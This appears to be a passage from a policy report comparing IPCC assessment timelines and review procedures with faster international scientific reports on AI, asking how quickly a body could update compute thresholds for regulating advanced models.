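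According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the strength of this response surprised the authors, who had worried about having too little to assess. So a request for a report can prompt the research it needs, at least in a field with thousands of researchers and existing models they can rerun with a different target. But other scientists will have had little time to test the results.

The Special Report on 1.5°C could not assess how drought had changed with the most recent half degree of warming, because too few studies dealt with it. It also gave little coverage to how much carbon land and oceans absorb, and the IPCC left much of that to the two reports due in 2019. According to the summary, the literature on the total cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C was sparse, and the report did not assess it. This was a large omission in a document meant to help governments decide whether to pursue the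 target, and Saudi Arabia had complained about the missing costs on the first day of the session.

Thin evidence also gave countries grounds to object. Saudi Arabia wanted to delete a paragraph on extreme weather because it relied mainly on one source. The draft summary that the IPCC (2018) had sent to reviewers in January mentioned, near the start, the constraints of the timeline and the available literature. In Incheon, Saudi Arabia proposed adding a paragraph about such gaps to the introduction, and the European Union replied that such a general warning would be unusual in an IPCC report. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III, offered as a compromise a sentence noting that each section of the summary identifies its own knowledge gaps. That seems better for readers because they can see which findings are weak, while a general warning would have cast the same doubt on all of them.

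### The cutoff for new papers

Authors could use papers that journals had accepted before 15 May 2018, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Although the process took 24 months, this cutoff for new evidence came only 20 days before the final draft went to governments and a little under five months before approval.

However, the newest papers received the least scrutiny. After the second review closed on 25 February, the authors could still add new studies that reviewers had pointed out. Nobody outside the author teams formally reviewed how the chapters used those studies, because the last round of comments was for governments and covered only the summary. A later cutoff would have brought in newer evidence, but more evidence would have entered the report without formal outside review.

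New papers could change important numbers, such as the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level. Estimates from the IPCC's previous assessment implied about 120 billion tonnes from the start of 2018 for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.5°C. Using newer studies with different methods, the special report raised this to 420 billion tonnes, or from about three years of current emissions to about ten. Waiting for the full assessment would have left governments with the older figure for several more years. But an estimate that changed by a factor of 3.5 between two reports may well change again, so governments would be wise to treat it as provisional.

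Suppose a body reviewing a compute threshold used the same cutoff, spent 24 months on each report and started the next as soon as governments approved the last. Just before each report was replaced, its newest evidence would be almost 29 months old. With a halving time of eight months, the drift would be about twelvefold, even if regulators adopted each new threshold on the day of approval. Overlapping reports would shorten the revision interval but require more authors or more work from the same ones.

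### The burden on authors and the rest of the cycle

An article in The Wire Science argues that a special report takes almost as much effort as a full assessment report, because it goes through the same rounds of review and is only somewhat shorter. The comment counts are consistent with this.

The sixth cycle's special reports also drew on people needed for its main reports. Working Group I's support staff, who helped produce the 1.5°C report, had their own full report to prepare. In early 2019, the land report's authors were due to hold their fourth meeting while Working Group I's authors held their second and the other two working groups held their first. *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), a survey of Working Group I's authors, includes increasing workload and authors dropping out among its topics. Those authors also had to deal with a growing literature and a pandemic, so the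 special reports can explain only part of these problems.

It is harder to show that the 1.5°C report delayed the rest of the cycle. In October 2018, the IPCC still planned to finish the synthesis report in the first half of 2022, at most 80 months after the cycle opened. The fifth cycle had taken 79. The plan therefore fitted three special reports into a cycle of ordinary length, and most of the slippage to 89 months came after the pandemic began. The plan may have been too optimistic, and a cycle with fewer reports might have been disrupted less. The special report also helped the full assessment, which could draw on the research that scientists had rushed to do on 1.5°C.

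The Panel chose to produce only one special report in the seventh cycle, on cities. The article in The Wire Science defends this choice as a way to finish the main reports in 2028 and reduce the load on authors, particularly those from developing countries.

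## IPCC technical papers and yearly climate updates

IPCC technical papers skip several of the steps that made the 1.5°C report take two years, but they can't include new evidence. Scientists who wanted new figures every year have had to publish them outside the IPCC.

### The rules for a technical paper

Under the IPCC's procedures, a technical paper starts with a decision by the Panel or a request from the UN climate convention. The Bureau can agree to the convention's request without waiting for the Panel's next session, and the rules don't require a scoping meeting. Experts and governments review the draft together for at least four weeks, and the authors revise it with the help of at least two review editors. Governments then have at least four more weeks for a final review. The two reviews can therefore take as little as eight weeks, compared with 22 for the three reviews of a special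 report.

The authors finish a technical paper in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board. Governments never meet to go through the text. If the paper doesn't reflect a government's objection from the final review, the Bureau can add the objection as a footnote. One government therefore can't hold up a technical paper as it can a summary for policymakers. In return, the paper must carry a notice at the front stating that the Panel has not considered it for formal acceptance or approval.

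A technical paper still has some authority because governments have already accepted the reports it draws on. For the same reason, its main restriction is that it may not add studies that appeared after the last report. Authors may use the text of existing reports and the parts of cited studies that those reports relied on. They may also use the models and scenarios behind the reports, and can run new emission paths through them to see how much the results change, if they explain fully what they did.

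Under the same restriction, a body reviewing compute thresholds could use a formula from its last report to calculate how faster algorithmic progress would change the threshold, but it could not use a new measurement showing that progress had become faster.

### The paper on water

The best-documented example is *Climate Change and Water*, which the IPCC published in 2008. Most of the dates below come from *Technical Paper*, a presentation by Palutikof, who headed the unit that managed the work. The exact review dates come from the IPCC's *Progress Report* (2007).

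| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2002 | Two international water programmes ask for a special report |
| November 2002 | A consultative meeting prefers a technical paper after the fourth assessment |
| Early 2006 | Scoping |
| Late 2006 | Selection of authors |
| February 2007 | First author meeting |
| 21 May–17 June 2007 | Experts and governments review the draft |
| 6–8 August 2007 | Second author meeting |
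| 26 November–24 December 2007 | Final government review |
| April 2008 | The authors finalise the paper with the Bureau |
| June 2008 | Publication |

The water paper took just over six years from the request, and the IPCC spent more than three of those years waiting for material from its fourth assessment. The active work was not very quick either. It took 14 months from the authors' first meeting to the final text, only five fewer than for the 1.5°C report, which covered thousands of publications. Both reviews of the water paper lasted about the minimum four weeks, but 23 weeks passed between them, and the Bureau finalised the text more than three months after the second one closed.

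The workload was lighter, with about 2,300 comments in the first review, compared with 12,895 on the first draft of the 1.5°C report. The paper still ran to 210 pages, drawn mostly from the fourth assessment.

The IPCC rarely publishes technical papers. *Climate Change and Water* was, according to its cover, only the sixth in the organisation's first twenty years. The first, on ways to limit climate change, came out in November 1996, and the fifth, on biodiversity, in April 2002. These two and the water paper each appeared seven to eleven months after the synthesis report of the most recent assessment. A technical paper can therefore be fairly prompt if somebody requests it at the right point in the assessment cycle. A paper requested four years into a cycle would repeat evidence more than four years old, however quickly it was written.

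The IPCC once had a way to bring in new research between assessments. In early 1992, about a year and a half after its first assessment, it issued a supplement for the governments then negotiating the UN climate convention. The authors updated selected topics, added new emission scenarios, and left the rest of the 1990 report standing. They also reported that damage to the ozone layer had offset part of the warming from the gases that caused it. The main conclusions did not change, which was useful for governments to know a few months before they signed the treaty. Today's procedures have no separate category for such a supplement. An update that assessed new research and carried the Panel's endorsement would have to go through the full process for a special report.

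### Proposals for shorter reports

Many scientists have wanted the IPCC to publish shorter reports more often. In September 2013, as governments met to approve the first part of the fifth assessment, Myles Allen of Oxford University said that "a blockbuster every six years is no longer really helpful" (Insurance Journal, 2013). In *Time to change how the IPCC reports*, published in The Conversation, Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of three earlier reports, suggested the US National Research Council as a model. The council convenes a panel of experts when Congress or an agency asks a question, and its reports are rigorously reviewed but not tied to a timetable.

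David Griggs of Monash University made the most detailed proposal in *Nature* in 2014. According to Scientific American's *Do U.N. Climate Change Reports Need to Change?*, he noted that the Working Group I report had grown from 410 pages in the first assessment to 1,535 in the fifth. He wanted to limit reports to 1,000 pages and publish them every ten years, with short reports on fast-moving subjects in between. An editorial in Scientific American went further, calling for the IPCC to drop the big assessments and review its drafts in public on a wiki, so that reports could include science that was months rather than years old.

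Stocker and Plattner, who had just run the Working Group I assessment, gave the fullest reply later that year in *Climate policy*. They agreed that the burden on authors had become too heavy. In a survey of their Working Group I authors, more than 80% of the 172 who answered reported difficulty digesting the literature. But Stocker and Plattner thought a wiki would lack the robustness of formal review, and that yearly updates would duplicate what others, such as the American Meteorological Society, already published. They preferred a cycle of eight to ten years, during which joint teams would write "topical assessment papers" of about 80 pages. Each paper would have its own expert and government review and later become a building block of the full report. This would have let the IPCC respond sooner to new issues, though mainly by publishing smaller pieces, since they did not propose lighter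 review.

The Panel considered and rejected "rapid updates" in February 2015. *Five decisions the IPCC made today about its future* (Pidcock, 2015) reports that Renate Christ, then the IPCC's secretary, explained that every report needs three rounds of review and that more reports would mean more work for the same volunteers. The Panel kept full assessments every five to seven years and promised to make better use of special reports. It then ordered three special reports on top of the sixth assessment, which Stocker called "a huge burden on the scientists" in Inside Climate News' *Has the UN Climate Assessment Process Become Obsolete?* Scientists had to write both the short reports and the long ones, although most reformers had wanted short reports so that the long ones could shrink or become less frequent.

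In 2022 Corinne Le Quéré, who started the yearly Global Carbon Budget, suggested that the IPCC publish just a few established figures every year, such as global temperature and the remaining carbon budget, without a full review of the literature. Her proposal, reported in Climate Home News' *Leading scientists pitch for annual IPCC reports*, avoids most of Christ's objection, because recalculating a known quantity takes far less work than assessing a field. The IPCC would have needed a mandate from its member governments, and Le Quéré and her colleagues were looking for a country to sponsor the idea.

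### The yearly indicators

In 2023, a group of scientists began publishing yearly updates of the IPCC's key climate figures, in an ordinary journal and without a mandate from the Panel. The fourth update is *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 70 authors include Allen and both scientists who chaired Working Group I in the sixth cycle. They use over 40 global datasets to recalculate twelve sets of key figures from the sixth assessment (AR6), following its methods closely. They estimate, for example, that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025.

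This also answers much of Stocker and Plattner's point about duplication. Other yearly reports mainly describe instrument measurements. Forster and colleagues also estimate how much of the warming people caused and how much carbon dioxide they can still emit. These estimates require the kind of method that IPCC authors had to assess first.

The update appeared on 11 June 2026, 23 weeks after the end of the year it covers. The three reviews of the 1.5°C report alone took as long. The authors submitted the update on 14 April, the journal opened it for discussion nine days later, and the editor accepted the revised version on 2 June. Data on total greenhouse gas emissions were available only up to 2024, so they were more than 17 months old at publication.

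Three named reviewers assessed the paper. A full IPCC report has far more, but they have to check a whole field, while these three could treat most of the methods as settled. The published text shows some signs of haste, and still includes a promise to add a newer temperature dataset "in the revision of this paper". The journal's announcement, Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), gives the current rate of sea-level rise as about 1.8 millimetres a year, but in the paper that is roughly the average since 1901, and the rate since 2018 is 3.8 millimetres. Neither slip affects the main results, but a line-by-line approval session would probably have caught an error of that size in a headline figure.

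Governments don't nominate the update's authors, comment on it officially or approve its summary, so for them it has the standing of a good scientific paper. The University of Leeds coordinates the work under a contract from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, which runs the EU's climate data service. The authors hope the figures will reach climate negotiators and serve as a reference point for the next assessment. This informal standing may be enough for climate science, since no country's legal duties change when the warming estimate rises by a few hundredths of a degree. But in a dispute over a shared compute threshold, a government outside Europe could easily object to figures produced under an EU contract, even if it accepted the arithmetic.

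The timing of a yearly update would suit a compute threshold much better than that of a special report. If regulators adopted each new figure on the day it appeared, the evidence behind the threshold would be a little over 17 months old just before the next figure came out. With a halving time of eight months, the threshold would by then have drifted by a factor of about 4.5, compared with about twelve for back-to-back special reports.

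### When the agreed method stops fitting

The update can be fast because the IPCC had already settled the methods in its slower assessment process. Forster and colleagues say they do not consider approaches fundamentally different from AR6's, although they do replace datasets and models as better ones appear. These changes can affect the results a great deal.

The carbon budget is the clearest case. AR6 estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The 2026 update gives 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Emissions between those dates account for about 250 billion tonnes of the 370 billion tonne reduction. About 110 billion tonnes, or two and a half years of emissions at the current rate, come from changes in the calculation, which now uses newer models of how other pollutants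 affect the climate and a newer set of scenarios. The rest is due to recent years being warmer than expected.

Readers can see this because the authors publish the breakdown. For warming, they also rerun the old periods with the new data and methods. Human-caused warming for 2010–2019 comes out at 1.07°C, the same as in AR6, but the figure for 2017 rises from 1.0°C in the special report on 1.5°C to 1.12°C. That revision accounts for about a third of the apparent rise between 2017 and 2025. A body that updated a compute threshold could likewise publish what last year's threshold would have been under this year's method. Developers could then tell whether the threshold had moved because algorithms improved or because the reviewers had changed their calculation.

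Better data do not settle some choices about what to count. Forster and colleagues put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes, while national inventories give 45.7 billion, mainly because governments subtract carbon that managed forests absorb. Forster and colleagues keep the AR6 definition for their main figure and report the inventory figure beside it. AI regulators must similarly choose which operations count as training compute, and a small team updating the numbers should keep that definition until governments agree to change it.

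A yearly update can also reveal a problem it cannot solve. The rate at which the Earth accumulates heat has risen by about 40% since AR6, more than the authors expected. The possible reasons they list include measurement errors, a misjudged effect of air pollution, changes in clouds, and a climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases. If the climate does turn out to be more sensitive, scientists would probably have to reassess the relation between emissions and warming behind the carbon budget, and a team that follows AR6 is not set up to do that.

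AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner than the AR6 methods, which are still usable five years after governments approved them. If a slow international process named the exact tests for a threshold, the tests could be useless by the time governments had agreed on them. The process would also have to set a rule for replacing tests, for instance by requiring scores on the old and new tests from the same models. The indicators team similarly joins newer satellite records of sea level to the older tide-gauge series. Such a rule would not cope with a change like the move to longer reasoning, which weakened the link between training compute and capability. The yearly team could still produce a precise number by the agreed method, but it would no longer help much in identifying dangerous models.

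## Faster scientific reports on AI

Governments already get scientific reports on AI much more often than they get IPCC reports on the climate. The International AI Safety Report has appeared five times since May 2024, counting an interim version and two short updates, and a new UN panel must report every year. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for an international institution to oversee the most capable models. None of the three sets a legally binding threshold, so they move quickly with less at stake.

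### The International AI Safety Report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. The UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles the following February. The reports were to be up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature, and the process was to be public except where governments needed confidentiality. In a press release, the UK government named the IPCC as one of the models for these principles.

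The dates of the two updates in the table come from PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and the date of the second full report comes from AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

| Edition | Published | Months since the last edition | Evidence cutoff | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – | – | 17 |
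| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 8 | 5 December 2024 | 30 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 8.5 | some data from August 2025 | 18 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 1.3 | – | 13 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 2.3 | end of November 2025 | 33 |

The last column excludes Bengio, the senior advisers and the government nominees. With them included, the total is 75 experts in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) and 96 in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). More than 100 contributed to the second full report.

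Governments take part through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member, and the OECD joined for the first full report. Some nominees are officials and others are academics; in the first full report, for example, the American member worked at the Commerce Department and the Brazilian member was a professor. The panel helped shape the scope of the interim report and later commented on the full draft. Since the first Key Update, each edition has described the panel's role as "technical feedback only". The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has final responsibility.

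The *International AI Safety Report 2026* went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The second round resembles the IPCC's joint review by governments and experts. The process omits the IPCC's other steps that involve governments: the plenary session that agrees an outline, the separate round of comments on the summary, and line-by-line approval. Governments nominate advisers to the report, whereas in the IPCC they nominate possible authors.

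Governments had some say over the rules, because the advisory panel agreed on them with Bengio, according to the UK government (2025). Panel members are also expected to promote the findings at home, according to a notice in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. This may create a little of the ownership that De Pryck attributes to IPCC approval. But a professor who recommends a report to a ministry commits the ministry to much less than a delegation does when it approves a sentence in an IPCC report.

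### How much time the process saves

The interim report came out six months after the summit that commissioned it. Planning for the 2026 report ran from February to July 2025, which left about five months before the evidence cutoff. The team also published both Key Updates in those five months. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C took 50 weeks to write.

The newest evidence in the first full AI report was eight weeks old at publication, and in the second it was about nine weeks old. The IPCC's 1.5°C report was approved just under five months after its evidence cutoff. The delay before any regulator begins work is therefore about three months shorter for the AI reports.

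The evidence in the first full report was 14 months old when the second replaced it, compared with almost 29 months for back-to-back special reports on the IPCC's timetable. Publishing every year accounts for about 12 months of that 15-month difference.

With a halving time of eight months, the drift is about 3.4 by the time evidence is 14 months old. A regulator who tolerated a drift of 4 would reach that limit at 16 months, leaving only two months to bring a new threshold into force. The 60-day wait that Congress adopted in 2000 would just fit, but the EU's normal three-month objection period would not. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the drift after 14 months is nearly 15, and an annual report is too slow however quickly regulators act.

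### Evidence that arrived after the cutoff

The first full report was out of date in one important respect before it was published. After writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared test results showing that its new reasoning model, o3, did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Many experts, including Bengio, had thought one of these results was out of reach.

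Bengio addressed the new results in a chair's note at the front of the report. He explained what had changed and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The note avoided delaying the report but did not revise the assessments. An IPCC chair couldn't easily add such a note to a summary that governments approve line by line.

A reviewer of compute thresholds would most want this kind of evidence, because part of o3's improvement came from longer reasoning rather than more training compute. A threshold review with the same cutoff would have missed it.

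The Key Updates are a more organised answer to the same problem. In his foreword to the first one (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), Bengio writes that AI is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks. The report's leaders give reasoning models as an example in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer. These models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first report came out, and by October 2025 millions of people used them every day.

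The first update covered capabilities and their implications for several risks. In a year, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. In the second update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. Neither update revised the whole report, so a team of 13 to 18 writers could produce them alongside the next edition.

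The updates came less often than the foreword suggests. The first took eight and a half months, the second followed within six weeks, and the next full report came out ten weeks after that. No further update seems to have appeared between February and early December 2026, by which time the newest evidence in the latest edition was a year old. A threshold review that relied on such updates would need a rule for when to issue them.

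The updates also seem to have had less outside review. Bengio and colleagues thank five researchers for comments on the first update, while the 2026 report lists 18 companies, 30 civil society organisations and 71 individuals as reviewers. Accepting less review for the sake of speed is reasonable in a summary of recent developments, but a developer whose legal duties depended on an update would have grounds to complain.

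### Independence, quality and reach

The UK commissioned the report, holds the copyright and provides most of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. This invites doubts about the report's independence, but Bengio writes in both the interim and first full reports that the UK government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The government also describes its role as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The 2026 report had the same two hosts as the first, the UK institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

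Companies have an even more direct interest in the findings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report, which covers risks from their products. They have information that outsiders lack, so it makes sense to consult them. But their comments would need careful handling in a threshold review, because the US government once raised its export limit based on an industry forecast that proved wrong. The 2026 report's writers consider all feedback and use it "where appropriate". The IPCC is stricter and requires authors to answer comments in writing.

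A report with a late cutoff can still rest on old data, as the 2026 report's estimate of algorithmic progress shows. The report relied on a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year, although Anson Ho, one of the report's writers, published a guess of tenfold in the month it came out. Over 14 months, the study's range implies drift by a factor of 2.2 to 8, while Ho's guess implies a factor of nearly 15. Preferring published research to one writer's judgement was defensible, especially as Ho's own range was so wide. But research on algorithmic progress is thin and ages quickly, so a body reviewing thresholds would probably have to commission new measurements, which the IPCC does not do.

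The report also has limited reach. The UK drew the advisory panel from the 30 countries it invited to its summit, whereas the IPCC has 195 members. China has had a nominee throughout. The United States had one for the interim and first full reports but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition, though the report does not present that list as complete. If the United States did withdraw, its withdrawal did not delay the report. An IPCC summary normally cannot go ahead so easily when one large government opposes it. But a threshold that the United States did not accept would leave out many of the developers it was meant to cover.

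The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, recommended dividing scientific reporting on AI between two bodies. A UN process resembling the IPCC would cover many AI issues over several years and involve governments closely, to give its conclusions political legitimacy. A separate international body led by independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie warned that a purely technical process under the UN might water down its findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy of one that involves governments.

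### The UN scientific panel

The UN also chose a yearly cycle for its own panel. General Assembly resolution A/RES/79/325 of 26 August 2025 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years from 12 February 2026.

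The UN General Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. In the IPCC, by contrast, a working group's Bureau makes the final choice of authors. Because the General Assembly decided by majority vote, American opposition could not block the panel, though it might have under consensus.

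UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and says its members serve in a personal capacity and produce independent reports that governments can draw on. This suggests that governments do not approve the text, although they did approve the members. Before the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel adopt its final report by consensus or a two-thirds vote, so that a small minority could not delay it as in the IPCC. It also proposed advisory councils for industry and civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group.

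The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than 20 weeks after its members' terms began. An IPCC report needs at least 22 weeks for its three reviews alone. Filling the panel's seats took 24 weeks from the resolution, which was longer than it took to write the report. The panel has to present a report every year at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to UN News (2026).

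The speed had drawbacks. Delegates had five days to read the report's 59 pages before the Geneva meeting, which might have been a problem if they had been asked to approve it. The report is also very broad. Its main message, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, is that countries will not share fairly in AI's benefits unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. All 40 panel members, from all five UN regional groups, wrote the report together, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). That breadth is useful for inclusion, but compute thresholds need a much narrower assessment.

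The UN has therefore come close to the arrangement Carnegie warned against, an annual report by independent experts under the UN's name. The preliminary report seems to be the panel's only published assessment as of late 2026, so it is too early to say whether Carnegie was right about diluted findings. Bengio's team has moved towards the other half of Carnegie's plan by narrowing its 2026 report to risks from the most advanced AI. It left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel.

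### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a short statement, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

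Leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed at the launch. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and by early November it was about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the first to sign.

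The statement sets no timetable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres separately asked in November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The proposed institution is hard to compare with the IPCC because hardly any of its procedures exist yet. The signatories have not said who would write or review an assessment, or whether governments would approve it. They do suggest that states meet when a model reaches a certain capability, whereas the IPCC's Panel meets on a calendar. That would suit sudden jumps in AI progress, which a fixed schedule handles badly. But someone would first have to establish that a model had crossed the threshold, and a government that disliked the consequences could dispute the finding. If the states then had to agree by consensus, they could spend as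 long on their response as IPCC members have spent on their timetable.

The call includes a request that countries in all regions get access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which addresses one complaint from the IPCC dispute. Kenya, which signed the call, has objected to the IPCC's faster schedule because developing countries lack the time to take part. But the call provides no money for this access.

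Neither the United States nor China had joined by late September, which is a serious gap because many leading developers are American or Chinese. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for such rules at about the same time, so the US government's position is not simply that of American companies.

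### Why the lack of legal consequences matters

Governments may have let Bengio's team and the UN panel work quickly because neither group's findings are binding. A government can ignore a chapter it dislikes, and a company can accept an unflattering paragraph. If the same paragraph lowered a compute threshold, some developers would face new duties or have to cancel a training run, so they would look for errors in the evidence and ask their governments to do the same.

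The IPCC's experience suggests that low legal stakes only partly explain why the AI reports are faster. IPCC summaries are not binding either, yet governments have argued over them through the night because they know other governments will quote the approved text in climate negotiations. The AI reports have so far fed into summits and a UN dialogue, with no comparable treaty to negotiate. A treaty on compute thresholds would give governments the same reason to fight over the text, even if the reviewers only offered advice.

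The American export limit had legal force, but officials chose the evidence themselves, and GAO usually checked it after the decision. No one has yet tried to use a report written by independent scientists, without government approval, to change a binding limit on computing power. Bengio's note on o3 was prompt and candid, but it would have been an awkward test because he added it after the writing period had ended. If it had changed a threshold, an affected developer could have objected that the new evidence had not gone through the same review as the rest of the report.

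## Which IPCC steps could be shortened, and what is lost

The IPCC took 147 weeks to produce its report on 1.5°C, counting from the Paris invitation. The table breaks that time down by step and compares it with the minimum in the IPCC rules and with a rough floor for a review limited to what a compute threshold should now be. The floors are judgements and assume paid authors who are already in post.

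| Step | 1.5°C report (weeks) | Minimum in the rules | Floor for a threshold review | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts the request | 17 | – | 0 | Waiting for a session |
| Scoping meeting | 18 | – | 0 | Gathering experts |
| Panel agrees the outline | 9 | – | 0 | Waiting for a session |
| Finding authors | 20 | – | 0 | Gathering experts |
| First draft | 21 | – | 5 | Writing |
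| First review | 8 | 6 | 4 | Reading and commenting |
| Second draft | 15 | – | 4 | Writing and answering comments |
| Second review | 7 | 8 | 6 | Reading and commenting |
| Final draft | 14 | – | 3 | Writing and answering comments |
| Government comments on the summary | 8 | 8 | 0 (merged with the second review) | Reading and commenting |
| Revising the summary, waiting for the session | 9 | – | 2 | Both |
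| Approval session | 1 | – | 1 | Negotiation |

The floors add up to 25 weeks. The steps in the first four rows account for 64 of the 122 weeks saved, and nobody writes or reviews a draft during those steps.

### Scoping and finding authors

The Panel's meeting schedule alone delayed the 1.5°C report's outline by 26 weeks. The UN and the IPCC had earlier asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC. The resulting report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that the Panel took all its major decisions at yearly sessions, although important ones came up more often, and that the Bureau met too seldom to fill the gap. It recommended an executive committee of at most 12 people, including some from outside climate science, that could approve minor corrections or modest changes of scope between sessions. The IPCC had an executive committee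 by 2011, but the Panel still decides every outline and schedule itself.

A treaty that stated the question and the review dates would remove the steps in the first three rows. Governments could then no longer reshape each review, as they did with the 1.5°C report when they added subjects and cut chapters. That is a small loss when the question stays the same. But an outline fixed in 2023 would have had no place for reasoning models, so the authors would need permission to add a section on anything that makes training compute a worse guide to capability.

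Finding authors took 20 weeks, though nominations were open for only four. The relevant Bureaus then took nine weeks to choose, and the authors met five weeks later. A standing team of authors would avoid all of this with little harm to the review itself, but its members might come to defend their own earlier numbers. Under the IPCC's rules, author teams should include people with and without previous IPCC experience, and a standing team could keep such a mix by replacing a third of its members each year. The field is also so small that some authors would be judging their own published estimates, and they should probably leave those passages to colleagues.

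### Writing and expert review

The 1.5°C report took so long to write because its volunteer authors had thousands of publications to cover. There are about a dozen main published estimates of algorithmic progress, which a paid team could assess in a few weeks. The team would not have time to run new experiments, so any measurements it wanted would have to be under way before the review began.

The IPCC's fourth assessment provides the best evidence on what expert review misses. Its 2007 volume on impacts gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, acknowledges that the claim did not come from peer-reviewed literature or meet the IPCC's standards of evidence. About 2,500 scientists and other experts had reviewed the assessment and more than 190 countries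 had vetted it, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Errors Prompt Review by International Science Academies*. The mistake became a public scandal only in early 2010.

According to Deccan Herald (2010), the InterAcademy Council traced the false conclusions to a failure to examine the existing literature and take account of expert reviewers' comments. Reviewers submitted 90,000 comments on the drafts of the fourth assessment, or a few thousand per chapter. The Council warned that authors on a tight schedule might not consider comments carefully and could miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

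If a threshold review has to save time, it should shorten the comment period rather than the authors' time to respond. A shorter comment period loses some comments, but a shorter gap between drafts can leave authors unable to use any of them. The InterAcademy Council proposed one way to protect that time. Review editors would pick out the most significant issues soon after comments closed, and authors would answer those in detail, other substantive comments briefly, and editorial comments not at all. In IPCC (2011), the Panel welcomed new guidance for review editors and allowed up to four per chapter instead of two, but authors in the sixth cycle still had to answer every comment.

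Because a threshold is a single number, two or three outside reviewers could also repeat the whole calculation from the original data. Thousands of people read the IPCC volume containing the glacier claim, but apparently no one responsible for tracing the claim to its source got it removed. One critic's specific objection was enough to get MIRI to rerun its estimate of algorithmic progress.

Mistakes that get through shorter checks can easily cancel out the time saved. If the appropriate threshold halves every eight months, setting it at twice that level does as much harm as an eight-month delay.

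Correcting a published mistake can also be slow. The error procedure the IPCC adopted in 2011 is quick when a chapter's authors agree that they were wrong. If they disagree, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a first review group, which has two months to respond. If the dispute continues, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint an independent committee, which has another two to propose what to do. These deadlines add up to eight months, and some decisions have no deadline. The procedure also covers only errors that authors could have avoided with what they knew at the time, so nobody can use it to add evidence from after the cutoff.

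### Government comments

Governments need longer than individual experts to review a draft because each sends one combined set of comments, which several ministries usually have to agree on. The IPCC normally gives governments at least eight weeks for a report but only four for a technical paper, so four weeks is feasible for a short document, at least for governments with enough staff.

Shortening this step saves about as many weeks as shortening the expert review, but it is hardest on states with small staffs. Some developing countries have already raised that objection in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable, and it would be stronger against a threshold review that ran every year.

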